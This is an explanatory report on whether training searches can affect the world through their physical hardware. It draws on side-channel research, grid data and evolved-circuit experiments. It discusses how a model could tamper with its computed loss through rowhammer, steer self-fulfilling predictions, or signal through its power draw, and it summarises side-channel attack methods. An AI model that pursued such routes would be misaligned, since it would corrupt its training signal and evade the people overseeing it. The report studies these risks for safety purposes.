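# Whether a pure model-fitting search can affect the world through its physical substrate

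## What is a pure model-fitting search, and what would count as affecting the world?

A model-fitting search is a procedure that tries out hypotheses about data and keeps the ones that score best. Statisticians run one when they fit a straight line to measurements, and AI companies run a far larger one when they train a language model on text. Mathematically, the procedure only returns a hypothesis, but it runs on a physical machine, the substrate, which draws power, gives off heat and radio noise, takes time and occasionally makes arithmetic errors.

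The difference matters in AI safety because some researchers have hoped to build powerful systems as passive learners, which only fit or predict data and have no actions to choose. If such a learner could affect the world through its hardware, part of the case for its safety would fail. Whether it could depends largely on what "affect" means, since every computation affects the world a little.

### The parts of the search

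A hypothesis space, data, a score and an update rule together specify a model-fitting search. The hypothesis space is the family of candidates, which an engineer chooses in advance. In the introductory example of *Machine Learning for Quantum Computing Specialists* (2024), it is the family of straight lines, y = w₁x + w₀, so the data only have to determine the slope w₁ and the offset w₀. Each candidate is therefore a pair of numbers. In larger families, a candidate is likewise a set of numbers. As Jung (2018) points out in *Machine Learning*, searching for a good function is equivalent to searching for a good set of weights, the numbers that pick out one function from the family.

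A search might fit a straight line to three data points, (1, 2), (2, 5) and (3, 4). A common score is the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points, and lower is better. The line y = x + 2 gives 3, 4 and 5, which is off by one each time, so it scores 3. The line y = 2x + 1 gives 3, 5 and 7 and scores 1 + 0 + 9 = 10, so the search ranks it below the first. An update rule might change the slope or the offset slightly, score the new line, and keep the change if the score falls. With enough repetitions, the search ends near y = x + 1.67, which has the lowest score any straight line can get on these points, about 2.67.

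Next-word training has the same parts. A hypothesis is one setting of the weights of a neural network, perhaps many billions of numbers, and the data are existing text. The usual score, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next word. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training software works out how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) lists these parts in its glossary, along with the step size, which sets how far each update moves the weights.

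All of these are mathematical objects. The computer usually comes into the description only as a limit on the available computation. For example, *Components of Machine Learning* (Jung, 2019) requires the hypothesis space to be small enough to search efficiently.

A pure model-fitting search therefore seems harmless. A line fitter returns two numbers, a language-model run returns a file of weights, and neither acts on the world. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) count it as a safety advantage of question-answering systems that they do not directly affect the world or plan far ahead. There is also a good reason for the intuition, which is that the update rule responds to the score. A property that never shows up in the score cannot help a hypothesis survive, however striking its physical consequences may be.

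### The score on paper and the score in the machine

"The score" can mean two things, though. The nominal loss, f(θ), is the error that the algorithm as written assigns to a setting θ of the weights. The computed loss, F(θ), is the number that the physical machine produces. Normally f(θ) = F(θ), but they differ at any θ for which merely running the model corrupts the processor, so that the register holding the loss contains different bits from those the algorithm prescribes. The notation comes from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in the discussion beneath the post *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021).

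An exchange two years earlier had reached much the same conclusion. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that a predictor cannot tamper with its score if, during training, only a secure automatic system sees its output and that system only measures the distance between the output and the correct label. Alex Turner objected that this was a large assumption, because a physical system computes the loss and nothing grades the answer "Platonically". Dai then distinguished the "actual loss", the true distance between output and label, from the "computed loss", the output of the physical grading system. A model that minimised the actual loss would behave exactly like one that minimised the computed loss in every episode without tampering, so a training record that contains no tampering cannot be used to distinguish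 them.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Standard models treat the reward function as fixed, but a physical system in the world computes it, and an agent could modify that system.

### Three grades of effect

Now that f and F are defined, we can describe the kinds of physical effect a search might have. The line-fitting example illustrates two of them.

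An incidental effect plays no part in which hypotheses the search keeps. A computer comparing y = x + 2 with y = 2x + 1 warms the room slightly, and one candidate may well take a little more energy to evaluate than the other. But the search drops y = 2x + 1 because it scores 10 against 3 for y = x + 2, and it would drop the same candidate if a clerk did the arithmetic on an abacus.

An effect is selected if the search keeps a hypothesis because the effect improved its score. Suppose that the machine stores each score as a four-bit binary number, and that evaluating y = 2x + 1 always switches off the leading bit because of a memory fault. The nominal loss is still 10, or 1010 in binary, but the machine records 0010, so the computed loss is 2. This is lower than the rival line's loss of 3, and even lower than 2.67, the lowest nominal loss any line can have. A search that compares recorded scores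 will keep y = 2x + 1 because of the fault, but would keep the rival if the memory were repaired. The line itself is just two numbers, with no representation of the memory and no aim.

Byrnes proposes the same counterfactual for neural networks. In the example, weight number 9876 has the value 1.2345, which is part of a pattern that exploits rowhammer, a memory fault in which frequent access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows. The weight has this value because the highest-scoring model has it, but it is still true that the weight would have had some other value on chips without the fault.

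A planned effect occurs because the running model represents the consequences of a physical event and aims at them. A straight line cannot do this, but a large network fitted to text about computer hardware could contain a description of memory faults, and conceivably of the kind of machine it runs on. A flipped bit in the record of the loss would be a planned effect if the network, while producing a guess, compared several possible next steps, predicted that one pattern of memory access would flip the bit, and took that step for that reason. A planned effect need not also be selected, because a model might aim at something that did not improve its score, such as sending a signal out of the building by varying the power draw.

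The grades require different evidence. An experimenter can establish that an effect exists with a meter. Showing that it was selected requires changing the hardware and seeing whether a different hypothesis wins. Showing that it was planned requires finding out what the model's internal steps represent, which is much harder.

### Byrnes's distinction

Byrnes drew the boundary slightly differently, in terms that still appear in discussions of the subject. Each step of a running algorithm has "within-universe" consequences, which occur entirely inside the intended algorithm, meaning the algorithm running without hardware errors. These consequences would follow, for the same reasons, if the program ran under homomorphic encryption (a method of computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it) in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A step may also have "4th-wall-breaking" consequences,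 whose causal chain passes through the real world outside the algorithm. Transistors acting on one another during normal computation do not count as part of that outside world.

In the bunker, y = x + 2 still scores 3, and the search still ranks it above a line that scores 10. Warmth no longer reaches an office upstairs, but nothing in the search depended on it. The lucky memory fault would very probably disappear too, since encrypted arithmetic uses memory in a different pattern, and then y = 2x + 1 would lose its place. The bunker is best treated as a test of why the search takes the steps it does. Real encrypted computation heats its surroundings like any other computation, but that does not matter as long as the heat does not help explain which steps occur.

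Byrnes calls processing within-universe when no operation is more likely to happen because of its anticipated 4th-wall-breaking consequences, and 4th-wall-breaking otherwise. When a reader objected that every processing step has some effect on the outside world, Byrnes agreed and compared such effects to those of a butterfly whose wingbeat in Mexico may bring about a tornado in Kansas three months later. The tornado doesn't help a biologist explain why the butterfly flaps its wings or why it is built the way it is.

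The word "anticipated" is a little misleading, because Byrnes does not require an explicit prediction. One of the post's examples is a robot that learns by simple trial and reward. It first moves an actuator at random. If a reward follows, the robot becomes more likely to repeat the operation, which from then on happens partly because of its effect on the world. So 4th-wall-breaking processing includes both selected and planned effects, while a purely within-universe process has only incidental effects. Distinguishing selected from planned effects is useful because a search could produce selected effects with hypotheses far too simple to produce planned ones.

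A learner can try to predict itself without breaking the fourth wall. Byrnes describes a learner that receives its own internal activations from one video frame as extra things to guess at the next frame. Such a learner may only try to guess these activations, and get many of them wrong. It would break the fourth wall only if it adjusted them to make the next guess easier.

Byrnes suspected that training on fixed data would not push a model to start taking its own physical effects into account, because a small step in that direction would not improve its score even slightly. Evan Hubinger replied that training might still produce a model that tries to change the world, even though trying to does not improve its score, because such a model could be a simple solution to the training problem. The disagreement is about planned effects, and the experiment with different chips would not settle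 it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

People who worry about predictors have mostly worried about predictions that come true because somebody heard them, a more familiar problem than memory faults. Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, as the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, illustrated it with a bank run. Depositors who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

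In 1954 the economists Grunberg and Modigliani treated the idea mathematically, separating private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can change the course of events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, restate their question with a response function R. An announced prediction ŷ produces the outcome y = R(ŷ), where both lie between 0 and 1. The prediction comes true when ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes ŷ a fixed point of R. If R is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because its curve crosses the unit square from left to right and so must meet the diagonal. With R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.5ŷ, for example, announcing 0.6 produces 0.6, but announcing 0.3 produces 0.45 and so makes the prediction false.

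There are often several fixed points, and *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor whose score depends on what happens could in principle reduce its loss by choosing among them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. The prediction causes the company to collapse, and the system receives a perfect score.

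A prediction can also earn the best expected score without being accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For a certain type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without the extra care and 20 percent with it. No prediction is accurate, because any prediction above 70 percent lowers the risk to 20 percent and any other leaves it at 90 percent. The best expected score comes from predicting exactly 70 percent, which means the patient doesn't get the extra care. Under a squared-error score, the expected penalty for this prediction is 0.13, compared with 0.65 for predicting 90 percent. Predicting 90 percent would have saved most of these patients.

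Whether training would find such answers is a separate question. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, published in October 2019, made it well known among AI safety researchers. Its characters argue about what a prediction machine will become when its predictions influence events. One of them, a mathematician, says that training only pulls each prediction towards what was observed, so the machine may go in circles and never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction. Hudson's hospital example supports this view, since ordinary gradient training would swing back and forth across the 70 percent line, and only a predictor that somehow optimised its score directly would stop there. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) consider a model that solves for self-consistent predictions itself. Such a model would have an incentive to find fixed points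 that are stable and likely, though they do not assume that models will generally maximise accuracy in this way.

### Why data fixed in advance helps

The simplest remedy is to train on guesses about things that have already happened, which Byrnes calls postdictive training. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early large language model, the software hid the next word of a text and had the model guess it, but the text had probably been written years earlier. By contrast, a passenger might predict at eight o'clock that a train will arrive early, see it arrive late at a quarter past nine, and then correct the reasoning behind the prediction. The passenger is training on a real prediction, which could have influenced the event before it happened. A guess about an existing text cannot change what its author wrote, so the ordinary incentive for self-fulfilling predictions disappears.

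If the data depend on a model-fitting search's guesses, the search can come to favor guesses that make themselves true. Byrnes imagines people secretly watching a learner's running guesses about stock prices. They buy when it predicts a rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they dislike betting against stocks. The learner is therefore wrong about falls more often than rises, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Each guess was about a price already on its way in, but earlier guesses had helped set that price.

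Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens after training. Everitt and colleagues hold that a system trained on independent labels will keep acting as if its answers had no influence, even if they do. Hudson is less sure, and lists four ways the problem could arise, including generalisation from historical data to a setting where the model can influence outcomes.

In all these cases, an output affects the world through people who learn of it. Depositors, traders or hospital staff act on it, and their actions change what the predictor later has to predict. This report is about effects through the physical substrate, which could occur even if nobody ever read an output. In such an effect, the computation changes the memory, the clock or the power supply, which may in turn change the score.

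Postdictive training protects much less against effects through the hardware, and Byrnes makes an explicit exception for a learner that gets at the answer by rowhammer. The next word of a training text was settled long ago, but the copy used for scoring is stored as electric charge in the same machine that runs the model.

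## What physical effects does a training run have, whatever it is fitting?

Every training run affects its surroundings, mostly in the same ways whether the network is learning French grammar or used-car prices. A computer gives off heat, draws a changing current, emits radio waves, makes faint sounds and takes time to run. Most of these effects are small, but the power draw of the largest runs now worries electricity grid operators.

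### Heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that some of the heat is unavoidable. His principle concerns operations that lose information, such as clearing a memory cell. Before the operation the cell may hold 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0 in either case, so nobody can tell from the cell what it held before. According to the principle, the lost distinction has to reappear in the surroundings as entropy, a measure of how much about their exact state remains unknown. The increase is at least k ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At absolute temperature T, the machine must therefore give off heat of at least

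E = kT ln 2.

At 20 °C (293 kelvin), this comes to about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Clearing a four-bit register like the one that held the scores in the line-fitting example takes at least four times as much energy, about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A circuit that can clear any score uses the same amount whether the score was 10 or 3.

A machine could in principle avoid releasing this heat by never losing information, so that every step could be run backwards. But a model-fitting search loses information by design. The line fitter ends near y = x + 1.67 whichever line it starts from, so the starting line can't be recovered from the answer, and each update overwrites the previous slope and offset. A reversible version would have to keep a record of everything the ordinary one discards, and erasing that record later would release the heat.

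Real chips give off far more heat than Landauer's bound requires. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training language models, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is roughly 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation, or some 250 million times the minimum for clearing one bit. Nearly all the heat comes from moving charge through wires and transistors, and better engineering could reduce it. Landauer's bound is useful here mainly because it shows that such a search must produce some heat.

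Heat also affects the speed of the computation. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the speed of its largest Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected the voltage and clock frequency of the GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. The heat had no obvious way to change which weights scored better, since a chip without faults computes the same loss whether it runs faster or slower.

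### Time, current, radio waves and sound

A side channel is an unintended physical route by which a computation leaks information. Researchers have mostly studied side channels in cryptography, where success is easy to test because an observer either recovers the secret key or does not. The same physics applies to any computation whose duration or current draw depends on the numbers it processes.

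Timing is the simplest case. Many encryption systems raise a number to a secret power. A common method goes through the binary digits of the exponent and performs an extra multiplication for each digit that is 1, so the exponent affects the total time. Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that total times can reveal the entire exponent, not just roughly how many of its digits are 1. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers being multiplied, so only a correct guess about a digit helps explain why the measured times differ.

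On a 120-megahertz Pentium computer, one multiplication took 1,167.8 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12.01. A full operation needed about 352 multiplications. When independent variations add up, the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number, so Kocher expected about 225 microseconds for a full operation. Over 5,000 full operations, the measured standard deviation was 235 microseconds, only about one part in 1,800 of the 419,901-microsecond average. Even so, 250 timings were enough to pick the right guess over a wrong one about a small piece of the exponent in 88.5 percent of trials.

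Random delays give limited protection, because the number of timings an observer needs grows only as the square of the noise. Kocher calculates that if 1,000 timings suffice when the times vary by 10 milliseconds, ten million suffice after the designer adds random delays that vary by a full second. Making every operation take equally long is difficult, and even then a change in power consumption may reveal when the real work ends. Kocher prefers to have the machine multiply its input by a secret random number before the operation and correct the answer afterwards. The timings still vary as much as before, but they carry almost no usable information because the observer no longer knows which numbers produced the delays.

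The current a chip draws reveals more detail about its computation than the time it takes. A transistor draws a small pulse of current when it switches, so the current into a chip depends on how many bits are changing at once. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun measured the current into smart cards while the cards encrypted data. A single recording showed the sixteen rounds of DES, then a standard cipher. The effect of one bit was far too small to see in a single recording, but averaging recordings reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number, or about 32 for 1,000 recordings. With that many, only a correct guess about part of the key produced clear spikes.

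A changing current also radiates. In 1985 the engineer Wim van Eck published *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, which described how an ordinary television set, with a little extra equipment, could display the contents of a computer screen elsewhere. Computer screens then drew their picture line by line, much as televisions did, and their electronics radiated the picture signal at frequencies a television could receive. Van Eck estimated that a television could pick up the signal from up to about a kilometre away.

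A computer's power supply makes sound because its coils and capacitors vibrate slightly as the current through them varies. A processor performs billions of steps per second, too many for a microphone to pick up individually, but a long calculation can change the load for thousandths of a second at a time, which is long enough to detect. In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014), Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer used this sound to recover 4,096-bit keys from laptops within an hour, with either a mobile phone beside the computer or a more sensitive microphone four metres away.

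### What running neural networks leak

Neural networks leak information by the same routes. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recorded the radio emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial chip that runs trained networks, and inferred each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91 percent accuracy. This works because larger layers keep the chip busy for longer, and different types of layer produce different patterns of activity.

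The text a model writes can leak information too. A chatbot usually sends its answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the interval before the next. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, trained classifiers on these sizes and intervals to recognise conversations about a chosen topic. They tested 28 language models from major providers, and for many of these the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure where 100 is perfect.

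The two findings are not equally relevant to whether a search could favour hypotheses because of their physical effects. In an ordinary training run, every candidate has the same layers and differs only in its weights, so a leak of the layer sizes is the same for all of them. A leak of the text a model generates depends on the weights, so it could, at least in principle, distinguish one candidate from another.

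Both studies observed finished models running. Individual guesses are much harder to pick out during training, because thousands of chips process large batches of text at once and a meter outside the building records only their total. The meter does record the rhythm of the training very clearly.

### Why demand swings when chips work in step

A large training run proceeds in short rounds. In each round, every chip uses its own share of a batch of data to calculate how the loss would change with each weight. The chips then exchange and average their results, so that every copy of the model receives the same update. No chip can begin the next round until the exchange is complete. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip draws close to its maximum power while calculating,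 but while waiting for the exchange it may draw little more than it does when idle.

Whether the chips' power draw changes in sync matters more than how much each chip's draw changes. Suppose 100,000 chips each spend half their time drawing 600 watts more than in the other half. If they all switch together, the total rises and falls by 60 megawatts. If each chip switched independently, most of the changes would cancel. By the same square-root rule as for Kocher's multiplications, the total would typically stray from its average by only about 0.1 megawatts.

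Meta's Llama 3 paper describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power consumption at the same moment, for example while all of them wait for a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or an exchange of results. The data centre's demand then changed instantly by tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid". Starting or stopping the whole job has the same effect, and Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, more than eight a day.

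Choukse and colleagues report that the power draw of the largest training jobs swings by tens or hundreds of megawatts. In their recordings from a production run, most of the variation had a frequency between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one swing every five seconds to three every second. Power stations cannot adjust their output that quickly. According to NVIDIA, they take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

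The frequency of the power swings is a separate problem, because parts of the grid have natural frequencies at which modest, repeated pushes can build up a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues list resonances below 1 hertz in long transmission lines, between about 1 and 2.5 hertz among neighbouring generators, and from 7 hertz upwards in turbine shafts, where a prolonged oscillation could crack the metal. On these figures, the recorded swings overlap with the resonances of the transmission lines and neighbouring generators but are too slow to match those of the turbine shafts. The pattern can change with the workload, though. Chatterjee (2026), of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives two ranges in which training could drive oscillations, 0.1 to 1 hertz and 5 to 59 hertz, and the higher range includes shaft frequencies.

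For comparison, Choukse and colleagues cite a malfunctioning power plant in Florida that set off grid oscillations in January 2019. The plant drove the grid with about 200 megawatts, and the oscillations stopped only when operators disconnected it. They caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a large training job's power demand could be much bigger.

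Engineers can smooth the power demand in several ways. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs useless matrix multiplications whenever a chip's activity drops, and it slows the main job by less than 5 percent. Newer Nvidia chips can keep their power use above a set floor. A simulated run with the floor at 90 percent of maximum power used 10.5 percent more energy. Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste less energy, since they charge during the lulls and discharge during the calculations, but they cost more. The paper recommends combining storage with smoothing on the chips.

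These remedies also show that the power swings are incidental to the search, even at a hundred megawatts. Firefly keeps the load on the grid nearly constant, while the training program still calculates the same updates from the same data. The search should therefore keep the same weights as it would without Firefly, apart from small differences in rounding. Choukse and colleagues measured speed and energy but did not compare the resulting weights, so this is an inference from Firefly's design, though it is hard to see how the result could be otherwise.

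### What grid operators have recorded

Oscillations from computing have already reached the grid. By May 2025, the American committee of CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, had listed one in the territory of the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, and another in that of the utility Dominion (CIGRE USNC, 2025). *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, March 2026) reported that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, had warned of cascading outages if the largest data centres remained unregulated. An earlier NERC white paper had highlighted the extreme power fluctuations of AI training.

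NERC then issued a formal alert on 4 May. It did so after observing sudden large drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", which left operators little or no time to respond, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, with no penalty for ignoring them. It recommends that planners find out how fast a data centre's demand can rise and fall, and whether it will train AI models, run finished ones or mine cryptocurrency. It also recommends that they study the grid again if a site changes to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

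Training has its own pattern of power use. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) attributes repeated facility-wide power fluctuations to the training of large language models, and finds no similar pattern when finished models answer queries. A grid operator might therefore recognise from the meter that a site is training a model, but would learn very little about what the model is fitting.

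The most dramatic recent drops in data centres' power demand had a different cause. The American Public Power Association reports that in 2025 data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts at once. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, describes how in 2026 they shed 3,000 megawatts within seconds from PJM, a grid that covers much of the eastern United States. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* explains that such drops can happen when protective equipment and backup supplies respond to a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. A data centre running payroll software could disconnect in the same way, so these events are poor evidence about training.

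Binding rules for large computing sites are on the way. In October 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) described proposed standards for sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or above. The standards still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. In November, NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

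### How a leak could become a selected effect

A training run can thus disturb a power grid without affecting what the network learns. A physical effect can influence the choice of hypothesis only if it differs between hypotheses, because an effect common to all of them cannot favour any. Somebody or something must then respond to the difference, and the response must affect the data or the score.

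*Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives an example that meets all of these conditions, in which people secretly trade on a learner's guesses about stock prices. Byrnes has them look directly into the learner, but they could instead use a side channel. For example, a trader with a power meter could tell from the current whether the learner expects a rise.

In an invented example, a group of stocks would rise on half of all days if nobody interfered. The learner assigns a probability p to a rise. When p is above 0.5, the trader buys, which increases the actual chance of a rise to 0.8. Otherwise, the trader does nothing. The response function R(p) from the discussion of self-fulfilling predictions is therefore 0.5 when p is at most 0.5, and 0.8 when p is higher.

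Suppose the learner starts with p = 0.45. Prices rise on half of the days, so training gradually pulls the guess up towards 0.5. Sooner or later, a few days of rising prices in a row will carry it to, say, 0.52, and the trader will start buying. Prices then rise on 80 percent of days, and training pulls the guess up to 0.8. It would take a long run of days of falling prices to bring the guess back below 0.5 and stop the buying, so the learner will spend most of its time near 0.8.

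With no trading, a guess of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. With the trader buying, a guess of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. If somebody disconnected the power meter while the guess was still 0.8, the average loss would rise to 0.92, and training would bring the guess back towards 0.5. The search therefore keeps the guess of 0.8 because of its physical effect on the world, which makes this a selected effect, and the learner does not need to represent the trader for this to happen.

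Byrnes's conclusion that predictions of falls gradually disappear is too strong for this simple model. For stocks that would rise on only 30 percent of days, the guess settles at 0.3, well below the threshold of 0.5, so the trader has no reason to buy. Predictions of falls would disappear for these stocks only if the guess occasionally rose past 0.5 by chance, or if the learner applied what it had learned from other stocks. A neural network might well apply it, since it uses the same weights for all stocks. Byrnes could not immediately think of a catastrophe from such a loop that did not sound far-fetched, but still considered it probably dangerous.

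The post offers several ways to prevent the loop. People can wait until training is over and learning is permanently switched off before examining what the learner has learned. They can look at its guesses during training but avoid any decision that might affect its data. Or they can tell the learner what they have read and done, so that it can learn that the price rose because people saw its guess and bought. Byrnes does not consider this last approach completely reliable, since the learner may make mistakes before it understands the connection.

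A hidden side channel weakens all of these precautions, because they depend on knowing who is reading the guesses. Forbidding all access to the learner does not stop a trader in the next building from reading its guesses with a meter, and an engineer who doesn't know about the trades cannot tell the learner about them. Byrnes raises a similar worry about the counterfactual oracle, a design by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke. This predictor learns only from occasions when nobody sees its answer, so the answer should not influence the event it predicts, but a side channel could let it have some influence anyway.

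Postdictive training on an archive of old prices gives better protection, since no trade can change the archive. But the data for a long run are not always complete when it starts. Meta, for example, added more recent web pages during the later stages of training Llama 3. In principle, a public reaction to the early part of a run could therefore appear in the data for a later part. For this to favour a hypothesis, somebody would have to pick out its guesses from the combined activity of thousands of chips and respond to them in writing, and the writing would have to make similar guesses more accurate. This is very unlikely to happen by accident.

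News reports about power swings could enter later training data much more easily. But they would not favour one hypothesis over another, because the swings are nearly the same whichever weights the chips are multiplying.

A training run's physical effects can feed back into the run without anyone's involvement. Choukse and colleagues propose an automatic safeguard that monitors a data centre's power for dangerous frequencies, slows the chips if it finds them, and disconnects equipment if slowing is not enough. A run that triggered this safeguard would slow itself down through its power draw, but the slower chips would still compute the same loss for the same weights.

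A training run's physical effects would affect the score if engineers ranked candidates by measured energy use, or if a memory fault such as rowhammer altered the recorded loss. The connection is more direct when the candidates are electronic circuits and the score is a voltage measured at the output of a real chip.

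## What did evolved circuits exploit when they were scored on real hardware?

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex began running trial-and-error searches in which every candidate was a physical electronic circuit. A computer generated the designs, loaded each one onto a device, measured its output and kept the designs that performed best. Engineers call this intrinsic hardware evolution because the circuits evolve on real hardware rather than in simulation.

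An evolved circuit's score is a measured voltage, and nobody calculates what it should be, as they could for a fitted line. Anything that changes the voltage, including room temperature and nearby equipment, can therefore change which circuit wins. Two of the Sussex experiments became famous for what their circuits depended on, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought them into the debate about AI.

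### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and exchanges signals with its four nearest neighbours. Bits in the chip's memory set each cell's function and connections. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, with one input and one output. Each cell needed 18 bits, so a 1,800-bit string, the genotype, described a whole circuit. No string could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

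The task was to distinguish two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, each supplied as a square wave, which switches abruptly between high and low. Ideally the output would go to 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A clock would make this trivial, because the circuit could count ticks between one rise of the wave and the next. But Thompson provided no clock, and none of the capacitors and resistors that engineers normally use for timing. A signal passes through a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Many people told Thompson, or at least thought, that it could not be done.

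The search began with 50 random strings. After scoring them, the program copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top circuit averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. The program spliced two parents' strings together at a random point with a probability of 0.7, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

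To score a circuit, the apparatus played it ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a random order that changed every time. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. If iₜ is the reading for tone t, the fitness was, apart from a constant factor,

| k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |.

A higher score is better, unlike with a loss. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs greatly between the two tones. Either tone can produce the higher voltage, because the score uses the absolute value of the difference.

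The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by about 0.7 percent to correct for an imperfection in the measurement. A wire from input to output is useless for the task, and its average voltage is the same for both tones because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the integration was slightly sensitive to frequency, and when both constants were 1, this caused the search to get stuck on wire-like circuits. Thompson therefore adjusted the constants until a wire scored zero.

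This small episode is arguably the closest the experiment came to a false score like the one in the memory-fault example. The search kept worthless candidates because the measured score differed from the one Thompson meant to give, but the wires did nothing to cause that difference.

### From noise to a clean signal

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 650, the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very odd waveforms in between. Thompson remarks that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

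By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, and the only remaining defect was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500 the output looked perfect, and the last rare spikes disappeared at about 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The run lasted two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones, since 250,000 tests at five seconds each take about 14 days.

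The odd waveforms can be explained by how logic gates work. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies very strongly. Its output therefore tends to go to one extreme or the other, and designers can treat it as a 1 or a 0 if they follow certain rules, mainly about when a signal may loop back to the cell it came from. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the cells could act as amplifiers with continuously varying voltages, and the search kept whatever raised the score.

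The score also had to reward small improvements. In earlier experiments Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and those experiments failed.

### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit needed. He first discarded everything that had no path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, and released any cell whose clamping lowered the fitness. Some clamps did too little harm individually for the program to detect, but their combined harm was considerable, so Thompson checked these by watching an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays a voltage as a moving line) for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he could not clamp without making the circuit worse.

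Some of the 32 cells had no path to the output. Clamping one of these, in the top-left corner, had only small effects, such as a few unwanted pulses or a slight delay. But clamping another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, even though its result wasn't sent anywhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

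### Heat, and a move across the chip

The circuit was sensitive to temperature, but less so than its reputation suggests. During the run, the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of about 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31.2 °C, it output a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around both tones.

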